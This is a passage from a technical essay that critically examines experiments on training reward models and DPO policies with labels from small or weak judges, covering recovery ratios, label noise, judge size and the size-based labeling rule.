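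Burns and colleagues leave open why the two kinds of task differ. One possible explanation is that a large pretrained model has already learned the answers to many benchmark questions, so the labels only have to indicate what the task is. The pretraining text probably contained some of the benchmark material, at least indirectly. On seven of the benchmarks, giving the largest models five worked examples often worked about as well as fine-tuning them, which also suggests that the knowledge was already there. A preference for one chatbot response over another depends partly on the annotators' instructions and tastes. A pretrained model is less likely to have learned these already, so the student has to learn more of them from the judge's labels.

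An experiment with generative fine-tuning gives this explanation some support. Before training the student on the judge's labels, Burns and colleagues trained it to predict the text of both good and bad responses in the comparison data, without preference labels. This raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model got the same extra training and also improved. PGR also rose when the judge got the extra training. However, some of the responses came from people or stronger models, so the student may have picked up information about good responses that the judge's labels didn't contain.

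Burns and colleagues also trained a chain of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before. This helped with chess puzzles, their third task, but not with reward modeling.

### Which errors the student learns

Random label errors average out over many pairs, but a reward model can learn systematic ones, so the more accurate of two judges doesn't always produce the better reward model. Suppose a judge follows a rule that picks the better response in 80% of pairs, but 20% of its verdicts are reversed at random. Its label accuracy is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. Given enough pairs, a reward model that averages out the random errors and learns the rule reaches 80%. A second judge follows a rule that is right in 75% of pairs and makes no random errors. Its labels are more accurate than the first judge's, but a reward model that learns its rule reaches only 75%.

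Burns and colleagues ran a simplified version of this comparison on science questions. They trained linear classifiers on a language model's internal features and gave the judge only some of the features available to the student, so that the student could reproduce all of the judge's errors. The student was barely more accurate than the judge. When they instead flipped correct labels at random, keeping label accuracy the same, the student was far more accurate than its labels. In a third test, they added random flips to the labels of one of the restricted judges, and the student recovered roughly that judge's original accuracy because it averaged out the random errors but still learned the systematic ones.

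The ChatGPT reward models also learned some of their judges' errors. Students often agreed with their judges noticeably more often than the judges were right, which is possible only if they shared some of the mistakes. When the student was much larger than the judge, its accuracy on human labels often rose early in training and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the data. Stopping when that accuracy peaked would have added about 5 points to PGR. Combined with generative fine-tuning, it would have brought PGR to 30–40%, close to the results on the other tasks. But finding the peak requires human labels, which aren't supposed to be available for training the student, so this is an estimate of how much imitation lowers PGR rather than a usable method.

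More labels from the same judge may therefore not help. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student trained this way should copy its judge perfectly, and PGR would fall to zero. More pairs can make up for less accurate labels only to the extent that the errors are random. Random error may be small for a trained judge like theirs, which always gives the same response the same score.

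Larger students agreed with their judges' errors less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy those errors. Burns and colleagues caution that this may not hold for human supervision, because large models were trained on a great deal of human writing and may be able to predict human errors much more easily than those of a small language model.

### Could noisy test labels explain the low figure?

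People labeled the test pairs in the reward-modeling experiment and presumably got many of them wrong. Tao and Li (2024), who used a judge with only 125 million parameters, dispute the OpenAI result in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*. They argue that accuracy on such a test set is not a good measure because human preferences are too unreliable.

Random errors in the test labels make PGR harder to measure precisely, but they don't lower it on average, so they can't explain a low PGR. By the agreement formula, they shrink every difference in accuracy by the same factor, 2h − 1, where h is the share of correct test labels. PGR is a ratio of two such differences, so the factor cancels. If a judge, student and ceiling have true accuracies of 70%, 72% and 90%, and 75% of the test labels are correct, the measured accuracies are 60%, 61% and 70%. PGR is 10% with either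 set of accuracies.

The objection is stronger for systematic errors, because they don't cancel. The ceiling model learned from the same kind of human labels that the test used, so it could gain points by learning the annotators' mistakes. A student that didn't learn one of those mistakes would lose points for correct answers. In the example, suppose that 2 of the ceiling's measured 70 points came from copying annotators' mistakes. Without those points, PGR would be 1/8, or 12.5%. For this correction alone to raise PGR to the 50% seen on language tasks, 8 points of the ceiling's 10-point lead over the judge would have to come from copied mistakes, which seems unlikely. If the student also lost 2 points for being right where the annotators were wrong, PGR would be 3/8, or 37.5%. The true recovery could therefore be well above 10%, but the judge also learned from human labels and probably gained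 from some of the same mistakes, which would partly offset the effect.

Burns and colleagues also didn't train a policy with the reward model, so their results don't show how much a few points of reward model accuracy would affect a finished chatbot.

### Later reward models with smaller gaps

A more recent experiment found much higher recovery in one model family and none overall in another. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained two judges, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 1.7 billion, on half of a preference dataset. The judges then labeled the other half, and students with 8 billion parameters were trained on those labels. They used six public datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, and averaged each result over three runs. The table gives the Llama results, with accuracy measured on held-out pairs from the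 same dataset.

| Dataset | 1B judge | 8B student | 8B ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.0% | 75.7% | 79.3% | 32% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 69.5% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 99% |
| UltraFeedback | 74.9% | 76.7% | 77.3% | 73% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 70.0% | 73.1% | 72.5% | 123% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 85.9% | 90.8% | 89.3% | 146% |
| RAIL | 89.2% | 90.2% | 91.1% | 56% |

Two of the students beat their ceilings, which gives a PGR above 100%, a sign that the ratio is unstable when judge and ceiling are close. For Qwen3 on PKU-SafeRLHF, the gap between them was 0.08 points, about one of the 1,222 test pairs, and PGR was above 1,000%. Adding up the gains and the gaps over all six datasets before dividing gives a steadier figure of 84% for Llama and −16% for Qwen3. Qwen3's students were less accurate than their judges on three of the datasets, and most of the loss comes from HelpSteer3,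 where the judge scored 75.7% and the student 72.7%.

The differences in points are more informative. The ceiling was on average 3.1 points more accurate than the judge for Llama and 1.3 points for Qwen3. The ceiling and the judge were both trained on the datasets' own labels, so this gap also measures how much size helps a trained judge. Each doubling in size added about 1 point for Llama and 0.6 for Qwen3. If the test labels contain errors, the true gains are somewhat larger. Across both families, students trained on the small judge's labels finished only 1.0 point below their ceilings.

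These results make it hard to treat 10% as a general figure for reward modeling, but they don't show what caused the difference. The Llama models had already received instruction training, while OpenAI's were only pretrained. This may explain part of the Llama result, since generative fine-tuning helped OpenAI's students. The data also differed, and Le and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters in each model, which could limit how closely a student copies its judge. The smaller difference in size is a less convincing explanation, because PGR at OpenAI was low even for models close in size.

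Le and colleagues' main concern is that a student can do well on the dataset it was trained on and poorly on others. The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 pairs picked the preferred response in only 54.4% of Anthropic Helpful pairs, not far above guessing. But a model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels reached only 61.0%. Averaged over all such transfers, students scored 6.4 points below an 8-billion-parameter model trained directly on the target dataset. About 5.2 of those points remained when the student learned from original labels instead of the judge's, so most of the loss comes from changing datasets, and the small judge's labels add a little over 1 point.

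A penalty that keeps the student's internal activations close to those of the original pretrained model cut this added loss to 0.2 points and removed the 1.0-point shortfall on the student's own dataset. The confidence term from the OpenAI experiments widened that shortfall to 1.6 points. The activation penalty may work by making the judge's errors harder to learn. But the ceiling models apparently trained without the penalty, so some of the improvement could be a general benefit that they would have gained too.

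## Very small judges trained on human labels

Tao and Li trained policies on a small judge's labels, which Burns and colleagues had not done. They concluded that labels from a judge with only 125 million parameters could match or beat human ones. They also tried larger judges, up to GPT-4, and found little difference between the resulting policies. If they are right, a developer who already has some human labels hardly needs to consider the judge's size. But much of the improvement in their experiment probably didn't depend on the labels being correct, so it is hard to tell what a better judge would have added.

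### Training and using the judge

The judge is OPT-125M, the smallest model in Meta's 2022 OPT family. The preference pairs come from Anthropic's public helpful-and-harmless dataset, in which crowdworkers chose between two responses from an assistant. After removing long examples, Tao and Li had about 100,000 pairs for training and 11,000 for testing. They split the training pairs into two parts and set aside the human labels in the second part.

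The judge is first trained on the first part with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches it to imitate the responses that people preferred, and then with DPO on the human labels. The result is a tiny chatbot, but it can also score any response using β log(π / π₀), the quantity that DPO uses in place of a reward. Here π and π₀ are the response's probabilities after and before DPO, and β is a positive constant, so a response that became more likely during DPO scores above zero. For every pair in the second part, the judge labels the response with the higher score as preferred.

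The policy, a larger model, is then trained in the same two stages on the judge's labels. It first learns to imitate the responses that the judge marked as better, and then it is trained with DPO. A comparison policy is trained the same way on the original human labels for the same pairs. Each trained policy answers the test prompts, and a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model scores the answers. The average score is the policy's gold reward, which stands in for human evaluation.

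Tao and Li trained the same policy, OPT-1.3B, on labels from four judges and from people.

| Source of the labels | How the judge learned the task | Gold reward of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | – | 4.63 |
| OPT-125M | Trained on human labels | 4.84 |
| OPT-1.3B | Trained on human labels | 4.78 |
| Llama-3-8B | Trained on human labels | 4.91 |
| GPT-4 | Prompted only | 4.52 |

OPT-125M's labels also did slightly better than human labels, by 0.20 to 0.71 points, with six other policies, which had between 2.7 and 13 billion parameters and came from four model families. Even when the judge learned from only a sixteenth of the dataset, or roughly 6,000 pairs, its labels produced a policy close to the one trained on human labels.

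### Too noisy to rank the judges

The scores in the table span 0.39 points, which Tao and Li take as evidence that the size of the judge matters little. When they repeated the comparison between OPT-125M and human labels on five other random splits of the data, the policies averaged 4.81 and 4.67, respectively, with standard deviations of about 0.35 and 0.37 (variances of 0.12 and 0.14). A single repeat could therefore change a policy's score by almost the full range of the table. Some of this variation comes from the split and would affect every judge alike, but with only one run per judge, the rest could easily hide a modest effect of size.

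Policy scores also differed about as much between judges of almost the same size as between judges of very different sizes. The OPT-1.3B policy scored 4.55 with GPT-Neo-125M and 4.87 with Pythia-160M, two other small judges. The Mistral-7B policy scored 7.27 and 8.01 with the same two judges.

Only OPT-125M and OPT-1.3B belong to the same family and had the same training. OPT-1.3B is about ten times as large, and its labels led to a score 0.06 points lower. Llama-3-8B is a newer model, so its result doesn't separate the effect of size from that of capability. GPT-4 differs in both size and capability and wasn't trained on the dataset's labels, so its low score can't be attributed to size. A prompted judge has to guess what the annotators wanted, which may be a disadvantage, but a gap of 0.32 points in one run is weak evidence that a model with 125 million parameters labels better than GPT-4.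 Tao and Li report label accuracy only for OPT-125M, so their experiment doesn't show how accuracy changed with size.

The small judge's labels beat human labels in seven comparisons out of seven, but this is weaker evidence than seven independent wins would be. The seven policies apparently learned from the same set of OPT-125M labels, so a judge or data split that was favorable by chance would have helped all of them. Tao and Li also had GPT-4 compare the answers of five pairs of policies on 100 prompts, and the policies trained on the judge's labels won about half the time. It seems safer to conclude that the two kinds of labels worked about equally well.

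### How much of the gain depends on correct labels?

OPT-125M's labels matched the human labels on only 60.6% of pairs. If the errors were random, training would need about 22 times as many pairs as with perfect labels, according to the 1/(1 − 2e)² rule. Yet gold reward rose by 2.61 points for the policy trained using OPT-125M's labels, compared with 2.41 for the one trained using human labels.

To find out why, Tao and Li split the judge's labels into those that matched the human labels and those that contradicted them, and trained a policy on each group. The policy trained only on the contradicting labels still gained 1.79 points, more than two-thirds of the full improvement.

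Part of the explanation is that Tao and Li measure these gains from a pretrained OPT-1.3B, which has never learned to answer as an assistant. The first stage of training teaches it to imitate assistant responses from the dataset. Even the responses that people rejected averaged 4.23 points of gold reward, while the pretrained model's own answers averaged about 2.2, so imitating either response in a pair would probably help. In a separate test, DPO on the judge's labels raised gold reward by 1.61 points without the imitation stage and 2.61 with it.

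A control with random errors helps separate the two effects. Tao and Li flipped a random 39.4% of the human labels, so that the share of correct labels matched the judge's. They also trained some policies on only the flipped pairs and others on only the unflipped ones. The table ranks all these runs by how well their labels agree with the gold reward model, measured as the average gold score of the preferred responses minus that of the rejected ones.

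| Pairs used for training | Labels matching humans | Average gap in gold reward | Policy's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 39.4% of pairs, all labels flipped | 0% | about −1.5 | −0.69 |
| Judge's labels that contradict humans | 0% | −0.36 | +1.79 |
| All pairs, 39.4% of human labels flipped at random | 60.6% | about 0.3 | +1.69 |
| All pairs, judge's labels | 60.6% | 1.23 | +2.61 |
| Random 60.6% of pairs, human labels | 100% | about 1.5 | +2.35 |
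| All pairs, human labels | 100% | 1.52 | +2.41 |
| Judge's labels that match humans | 100% | 2.27 | +2.56 |

The approximate gaps are estimated from the average gap in the whole dataset. A random selection of pairs should have the same average gap, flipping all the labels reverses the gap's sign, and flipping 39.4% of them multiplies the gap by 1 − 2 × 0.394, or 0.21.

Labels with a gap near zero carry almost no information about which response the gold reward model would score higher, but the two policies trained on such labels still gained 1.79 and 1.69 points. This suggests that about 1.7 of the 2.61 points gained with the judge's labels came from learning to write assistant responses at all, and about 0.9 from the information in the labels. The gain stops rising above a gap of roughly 1.2. All the useful label sets in this experiment, including the human ones, are above that point, so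 the experiment could show little advantage for a more accurate judge.

The estimate is rough. Each figure is from a single run, and the groups of pairs differ in size. The random control presumably used the same imitation stage, though Tao and Li don't say so. The gold reward of a policy after imitation alone is also missing, so the estimate relies on a guess of 1.7 points. If that guess is about right, the gap of 0.39 points between the best and worst judges is more than two-fifths of what the labels contributed, which is hard to call minimal. That gap is also about the size of the variation between splits, so the experiment can't establish an effect of judge size or rule out a fairly large one.

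The labels do matter when they are bad enough. A policy trained on randomly chosen pairs with every label flipped ended up worse than the pretrained model, because DPO more than undid the benefit of imitation.

### Errors on close pairs

The judge's labels and the randomly flipped labels both matched human labels 60.6% of the time, but the judge's labels led to a gain 0.92 points larger. Tao and Li explain that the judge's errors were mostly on pairs where the choice made little difference. The two responses in a pair differed by an average of 2.27 points of gold reward when the judge agreed with the human label, but by only 0.36 when it disagreed.

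The gap column shows an average of 1.52 points for human labels and 1.23 for the judge's labels, so the judge kept about 81% of the gap. Randomly flipped labels with the same accuracy would keep 21%. Label accuracy greatly understates how useful the judge's labels were for training here, because it counts a mistake on an almost even pair as heavily as a mistake on an obvious one.

Unreliable human labels are the other part of the explanation. In one pair, a user asks which vegetables have the most health benefits. One response suggests kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage, and the other asks whether the user means health benefits or nutrients. The human annotator preferred the question, while the judge and the gold reward model preferred the list. Across all the pairs on which judge and annotator disagreed, the gold reward model agreed with the judge 44.3% of the time. Tao and Li fairly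 describe this as the judge being better in nearly half the cases, but by the gold reward model's standard, the annotators were right slightly more often on these pairs.

GPT-4's choices were less consistent on the same pairs. Tao and Li had it choose ten times on each of 100 pairs and recorded the share of answers that went to the option it chose more often. That share averaged 0.84 on pairs where the small judge had matched the human label and 0.66 where it had not. Ten random choices per pair would average about 0.62, so GPT-4 was close to guessing on the disputed pairs. A much more capable judge might therefore have needed to learn the annotators' habits to match many more human labels, and it's unclear how much that would have improved the policy.

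All these results depend on a gold reward model, which learned from preference data and has its own biases. Two other gold reward models gave the same ranking of judge and human labels, but they may share those biases.

### Getting more accuracy from the same size

Afzali and colleagues also used tiny judges, but trained them with the Bradley–Terry loss to output a score instead of text. They compared this method with imitation followed by DPO, using OPT-125M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a 2024 model with half a billion parameters. On three sets of pairs from the Anthropic data, label accuracy was 63% to 69% with the Bradley–Terry loss and 52% to 57% with imitation and DPO. The Bradley–Terry judges were 9.9 points more accurate on average and took half as long to train.

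The 52–57% is lower than the 60.6% Tao and Li found for their judge. The data and training settings differ, and the method may also have been run differently. Afzali and colleagues describe the second method in one place as comparing the two responses' probabilities, without dividing by the probabilities before DPO. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it falls with every added token, and a judge that compares raw probabilities will tend to choose the shorter response. If they ran it that way, the comparison is unfair to the original method. Even against 60.6%, though, the judge with a score output seems to be a few points better at the same size.

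The number of human labels also had a strong effect. OPT-125M's accuracy, averaged across harmlessness, helpfulness and the two combined, was 60.4% when it was trained on 10% of the dataset, 63.1% on 20% and 65.6% on 40%. Each doubling added about 2.5 points. Accuracy then slipped to 64.9% at 50%, so the benefit had probably run out by then.

Changing a judge's training data from an even split of helpfulness and harmlessness pairs to 80% helpfulness and 20% harmlessness made the resulting policy 3.5 points better on helpfulness and 4.4 points worse on harmlessness.

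### Label accuracy from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters

Afzali and colleagues' most useful measurement for the question of size compares four judges from the Qwen2.5 family. All four belong to the same generation and were trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, so this comparison isolates the effect of size much better than the one between OPT-125M, Llama-3-8B and GPT-4. The table shows how often each judge matched the human label.

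| Judge | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 63.5% | 63.2% | 60.7% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 65.9% | 64.7% | 61.0% | 63.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66.6% | 65.3% | 61.6% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1% | 67.2% | 62.9% | 65.7% |

From the smallest judge to the largest, size grows by a factor of 14, which is 3.8 doublings, and average accuracy rises by 3.2 points:

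gain per doubling = (65.7 − 62.5) / log₂(7 / 0.5) = 3.2 / 3.81 ≈ 0.8 points

This is close to the gains of 0.6 and 1 points per doubling for Le and colleagues' models. The gain was largest for helpfulness, at about 1.1 points per doubling, and smallest for summaries, at 0.6. The average gain per doubling was 0.9 points on the first step, 0.6 on the second and 1.0 on the third, so there is no sign that it shrinks within this range.

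The trend is probably real, because accuracy rose with every increase in size on all three tasks. The individual figures are less certain. Afzali and colleagues report the 0.5-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on harmlessness as 63.5% in one part of the paper and 65.3% in another, a difference about as large as the gain from doubling a judge's size twice. If 75% of the reference labels are correct and the errors are independent, the judges' true accuracies would range from 75% to about 81%, rising about 1.7 points per doubling.

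The effect of size looks even smaller with OPT-125M as the judge. It has a quarter of the parameters of Qwen2.5-0.5B and is two years older, but in the comparison of training methods it scored 69.1% on harmlessness and 64.2% on helpfulness, compared with 65.3% and 63.1% for the Qwen judge. Neither more parameters nor a better pretrained model seems to help much when a judge learns this dataset's labels directly. Afzali and colleagues suggest that choosing between two given responses is a relatively simple decision. Noise in the labels, which limits every judge, may be at least as important.

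### Weighting pairs by confidence

A small judge can also help the policy by indicating which of its labels to trust. Afzali and colleagues multiply each pair's contribution to the DPO loss by the judge's confidence in its label, 2(σ(Δ) − 0.5), where Δ is the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.10, while a gap of 2 gives a weight of 0.76. In one pair from the Anthropic data, both responses read "You're welcome." The human label marks one of them as better, but the pair's weight is only 0.03.

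The formula fits the effect of random errors. If the judge is well calibrated, σ(Δ) is the probability that its label is correct. If e is the probability of an error, the weight is 2(1 − e − 0.5), or 1 − 2e. Random errors shrink the preference signal by the same factor, so each pair counts in proportion to the signal its label can be expected to carry. Afzali and colleagues call their weight well calibrated, but their argument shows only that it lies between 0 and 1. When a judge is confident but wrong, the weight makes the error worse.

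They evaluate a policy by its gold reward accuracy, the share of test prompts on which a gold reward model scores the policy's answer above the answer of the same model before DPO. A score of 50% means DPO made no difference. This measure removes much of the benefit of imitation, the main problem with the gains above. The table shows averages over harmlessness, helpfulness and the two combined. OPT-125M labeled the pairs for OPT-1.3B, and Qwen2.5-0.5B labeled them for Qwen2.5-7B.

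| Labels used for training | OPT-1.3B policy | Qwen2.5-7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, most confident 30% of pairs | 70.0% | 66.9% |
| Judge's labels, most confident 50% | 67.8% | 64.0% |
| Judge's labels, most confident 75% | 67.3% | 61.0% |
| Judge's labels, all pairs | 66.7% | 60.8% |
| Human labels, all pairs | 65.7% | 60.4% |
| Judge's labels, all pairs, weighted by confidence | 71.8% | 72.7% |

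Dropping 70% of the pairs improved both policies, but weighting the pairs worked better. Using σ(Δ) alone as the weight, which counts even a tie as half, lowered the Qwen policy's score from 72.7% to 69.4%.

The first and fifth rows of the table differ in both their labels and their pairs, so they don't show that a tiny judge labels better than people. The most confident 30% are presumably the pairs with the clearest difference in quality, and human labels might do as well or better on them. Afzali and colleagues don't report a policy trained on human labels for the same confident pairs, or on human labels with the judge's weights. Without those comparisons, the result supports using a small judge to select pairs more than it supports replacing the human labels.

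### Single runs and shifting baselines

Afzali and colleagues ran each experiment only once because of the computing required, and the same condition sometimes has very different scores in different parts of the paper. OPT-1.3B trained on human labels for the combined data scores 64.4% in one place and 71.5% in another, and Qwen2.5-7B scores 61.8% and 71.1%. Some setting may have changed between the experiments, but these differences of about 7 and 9 points are larger than most of the effects in the table. If the higher OPT-1.3B score is used, human labels beat the confidence-weighted labels, which scored 69.9% on the same data. The paper's headline claim, that 20% of the human labels with confidence weighting outperform all of them without it, is based on a difference of 0.6 points (70.3% against 69.7%).

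The results across policies are more convincing than any one of these numbers. Afzali and colleagues trained eight policies of 1.3 to 14 billion parameters on dialogue and again on summaries. Confidence-weighted labels beat human labels in 14 of the 16 comparisons. Labels from a judge trained and used as Tao and Li proposed beat human labels in 8 of the 16, about what one would expect if the two were equally good. With the OPT policies on summaries, they averaged 50.0% against 55.2% for human labels, although Tao and Li had reported that their judge's labels were better than human ones there too. When GPT-4 judged the largest policies, the weighted labels also did better on average.

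It is still odd that the unweighted labels did so well. On the combined dialogue data, OPT-125M trained by imitation and DPO was only 52.1% accurate. If its errors were random, a policy trained on its labels would need more than 500 times as many pairs as one trained on perfect labels. Yet policies trained on this kind of label averaged 61.2% on dialogue, compared with 59.9% for policies trained on human labels. The judge may have learned a preference that the gold reward model shares but the annotators don't. The policies' starting points may also explain part of the result. Before DPO, each policy imitates the responses that its own labels mark as better, so a policy with nearly random labels starts out worse. If Afzali and colleagues compared each policy with its own earlier version, a policy trained on a poor judge's labels would have had a weaker model to beat.

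### When the policy writes new responses

In all of these experiments, the judge labeled pairs from the dataset it was trained on. A reward model has to score new responses from the policy, which is harder. Afzali and colleagues tested this with a version of DPO in which the policy, Qwen2.5-3B, generates two new responses to each prompt and is trained on a new label for that pair. When their Qwen2.5-0.5B judge supplied the labels and confidence weights, the policy's gold reward accuracy was 55.1% on dialogue and 46.2% on summaries. When a publicly available reward model replaced the judge, the accuracy was 85.3% on dialogue and 66.9% on summaries.

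The public reward model also has about half a billion parameters, so the judge's size can't explain the difference. Afzali and colleagues attribute the judge's failure to a mismatch between the old responses it was trained on and the new ones it had to compare. They show that the two kinds of response occupy different regions when another language model converts them to vectors. The public model's training data may have been closer to what the policy wrote. A judge that is about 65% accurate on its own dataset can therefore be good enough to label the rest of that dataset but still be a poor reward model for a policy in training.

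## The Tülu 3 recipe with five different judges and with none

Tao and Li trained their small judges on human labels, as did Afzali and colleagues. Many developers of open models skip that step and prompt a large judge to label their pairs. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit lab, did this for Tülu 3, a family of chat models that it released in November 2024 along with the data and code. Its researchers tried five judges on the same responses, and a later group removed the judge from the recipe. The policies' benchmark scores hardly changed in either case, but there are reasons to doubt that a reward model would do equally well.

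### How Tülu 3 builds its pairs

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) adapts the pipeline that produced the UltraFeedback dataset. For each prompt, four models write one response each. They are drawn at random from a pool of open and proprietary models of different sizes and families. For some prompts, one response comes from the policy itself, which has already gone through supervised fine-tuning. GPT-4o rates every response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest average becomes the preferred one, and the pipeline picks the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. The 8-billion-parameter policy trains on 271,409 such pairs, using a version of DPO that corrects for response length.

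With this procedure, a judge's errors often leave the label unchanged. Two judges that agree on the best of the four responses will nearly always agree on the label, however they rate the other three. The models in the pool also differ widely in ability, so the best response is often easy to identify.

### Five judges on the same responses

To choose a judge, Lambert and colleagues took 10,000 random UltraFeedback prompts with their responses, had five models label them, and trained a policy with DPO on each set of labels. The table gives the scores. HumanEval and HumanEval+ test coding, GSM8K and MATH test mathematics, IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and AlpacaEval 2 measures the win rate in chat, as judged by another language model.

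| Benchmark | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 57.3 | 57.2 | 57.0 | 56.9 | 56.6 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.6 | 64.4 | 64.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 56.1 | 56.0 | 55.7 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 30.1 | 30.3 | 30.1 | 30.4 | 30.2 |
| BigBenchHard (reasoning) | 66.3 | 67.4 | 66.4 | 66.2 | 66.6 |
| HumanEval | 87.0 | 86.2 | 86.6 | 86.6 | 85.3 |
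| HumanEval+ | 80.7 | 80.8 | 79.4 | 79.8 | 81.4 |
| GSM8K | 75.3 | 75.1 | 75.5 | 74.8 | 74.8 |
| DROP (reading) | 62.7 | 62.0 | 62.6 | 60.7 | 62.1 |
| MATH | 20.3 | 20.1 | 20.1 | 20.9 | 20.1 |
| IFEval | 60.4 | 59.0 | 59.9 | 60.1 | 58.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 20.6 | 21.5 | 20.6 | 21.4 | 18.6 |
| Safety (six tests) | 62.7 | 62.8 | 62.2 | 61.6 | 62.2 |

The averages span 0.7 points. Lambert and colleagues call the judges similar and chose GPT-4o mainly for its price, speed and ease of use.

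The Tülu 3 paper reports only one DPO run per judge, so the noise has to be estimated from its other experiments. Repeating the supervised fine-tuning stage with different random seeds gave scores between 59.8 and 60.1 for five 8-billion-parameter models, and between 70.0 and 72.6 for three 70-billion-parameter models. The judge comparison presumably used the smaller size. If DPO varies about as much as fine-tuning, chance could explain most of the 0.4 points between the top four judges, but probably not the full 0.7. Poor training settings can lower the average by much more than that. In another experiment on UltraFeedback, making three passes over the data instead of one lowered it from 57.3 to 53.4.

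The Llama judges are the only two that both come from the same family and have published sizes. The policy trained on the larger judge's labels had an average score 0.6 points higher. The larger judge is 2.5 doublings bigger, so the gain is a little over 0.2 points per doubling, in policy score rather than label accuracy. More than two-fifths of the difference comes from AlpacaEval 2.

Whether 0.7 points is small depends on how much the labels contributed in total. DPO on UltraFeedback raised an early version of the policy from 55.7 to 57.3 at best. If the judge comparison started from a similar model, the 0.7-point difference between the best and worst judges is more than two-fifths of that gain. Lambert and colleagues don't report how often the judges agreed, so the five policies may have scored similarly because their labels were nearly identical or because the labels barely affect benchmark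 scores. All five judges were highly capable models for 2024, so the comparison can't show how a small judge would have done.

### No judge at all

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (July 2025), Geng, Ivison and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute replaced the judge with a rule. They kept Tülu 3's prompts and its fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter policy. Two Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, each wrote a response to every prompt, and the larger model's response always got the label "better." This saved about $10,000 in GPT-4o labels, and generating the responses took roughly 6% of the original computation.

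| Data used for DPO | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| The same 3B and 1.5B responses, labeled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs, labeled by GPT-4o | 63.0 |

The 0.4-point lead over the policy trained on the original data comes entirely from AlpacaEval 2, where the two policies scored 36.1 and 32.8. Without that benchmark, both average 66.1. The 3-billion-parameter model that wrote the preferred responses averages 57.5, well below the policy trained on them.

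Imitating assistant responses doesn't explain the gain here, because the policy could already answer as an assistant. In Tao and Li's experiment, such imitation probably produced much of the gain, whatever the labels. Geng and colleagues also tested imitation separately, on UltraFeedback pairs with all responses by strong models removed. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama on the preferred responses lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

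### How often the size rule is wrong

A smaller model sometimes writes the better response, so the rule mislabels some pairs. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel the 3B and 1.5B pairs, it agreed with the rule on 80.5% of them. If GPT-4o were always right, the rule would be wrong on 19.5% of them, and random errors at that rate would require about 2.7 times as many pairs as perfect labels would. The 264,806 pairs may have been more than enough to make up for the errors.

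Relabeling is the cleanest comparison in the table because only the labels change. The averages differ by only half a point because larger differences on single benchmarks partly cancel. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels scored higher on TruthfulQA than the one trained with the size rule (62.4 against 57.7) but lower on MATH (40.6 against 42.6). It also did worse on AlpacaEval 2, probably because its answers were about 200 characters longer on average and that benchmark corrects for length.

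*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) compares the size rule's labels with the correct answers on questions where those are known. This comparison is possible for only 17.6% to 23.6% of pairs, since both responses are wrong in most of the others. Among the pairs that can be checked, the rule is right on 84.5% to 89.1% of those from agentic tasks, in which a model works through several steps with tools, but on only about 66.5% of reasoning pairs. If the errors were random, about nine times as many pairs would be needed at that lower accuracy.

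The rule can also be wrong about a whole skill. On tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), Geng and colleagues found that the 3-billion-parameter Qwen scored 57.6 and the smaller Qwen scored 71.1. Labels that always favor the larger model therefore favor the less resistant one. Jailbreak resistance fell from 90.1 to 74.7 in the policy trained on these labels, compared with 79.1 for the original Tülu 3 data. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* describes another failure, with two models trained to answer questions using a search engine. Preferring the 7-billion-parameter model's responses to the 3-billion-parameter model's lowered a stronger policy's score on a question-answering benchmark by 1.3 points. The two models may have learned different things because they trained on tasks of different difficulty, which would make size a poor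 guide to quality.

### Reversing the labels

Reversing the preference labels should do harm if their direction matters. Geng and colleagues first tested this with a quality they could count, the number of bold section headings in a response. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 5.9 headings on average before DPO. After DPO on pairs in which the preferred response had three headings and the other had two, it averaged 81.1, although no training response had more than three. It averaged 1.1 when the labels were reversed and 6.1 when both responses in each pair had three headings.

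For general quality, the effect was much smaller. Geng and colleagues used 50,000 prompts to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. Its average benchmark score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. With every label reversed, it fell to 63.2. Both changes were in the expected direction, but switching from mostly right to mostly wrong labels lowered the average by only 1.1 points. A difference of a few percentage points in label accuracy, as one might expect between GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, would be very hard to detect with benchmarks like these.

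*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) reports an even weaker dependence on the labels in mathematics. One model wrote several solutions to each of 3,500 problems, and four versions of an 8-billion-parameter policy were each trained on a different kind of pair: a correct solution over an incorrect one, two correct ones, two incorrect ones, or an incorrect solution over a correct one. The policy started at about 71.1%, and all four versions finished between 71.9% and 73.0%, including the one trained on systematically wrong labels. Some of what DPO teaches is presumably unrelated to correctness, such as how to lay out a solution.

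### Why two weak models can improve a stronger one

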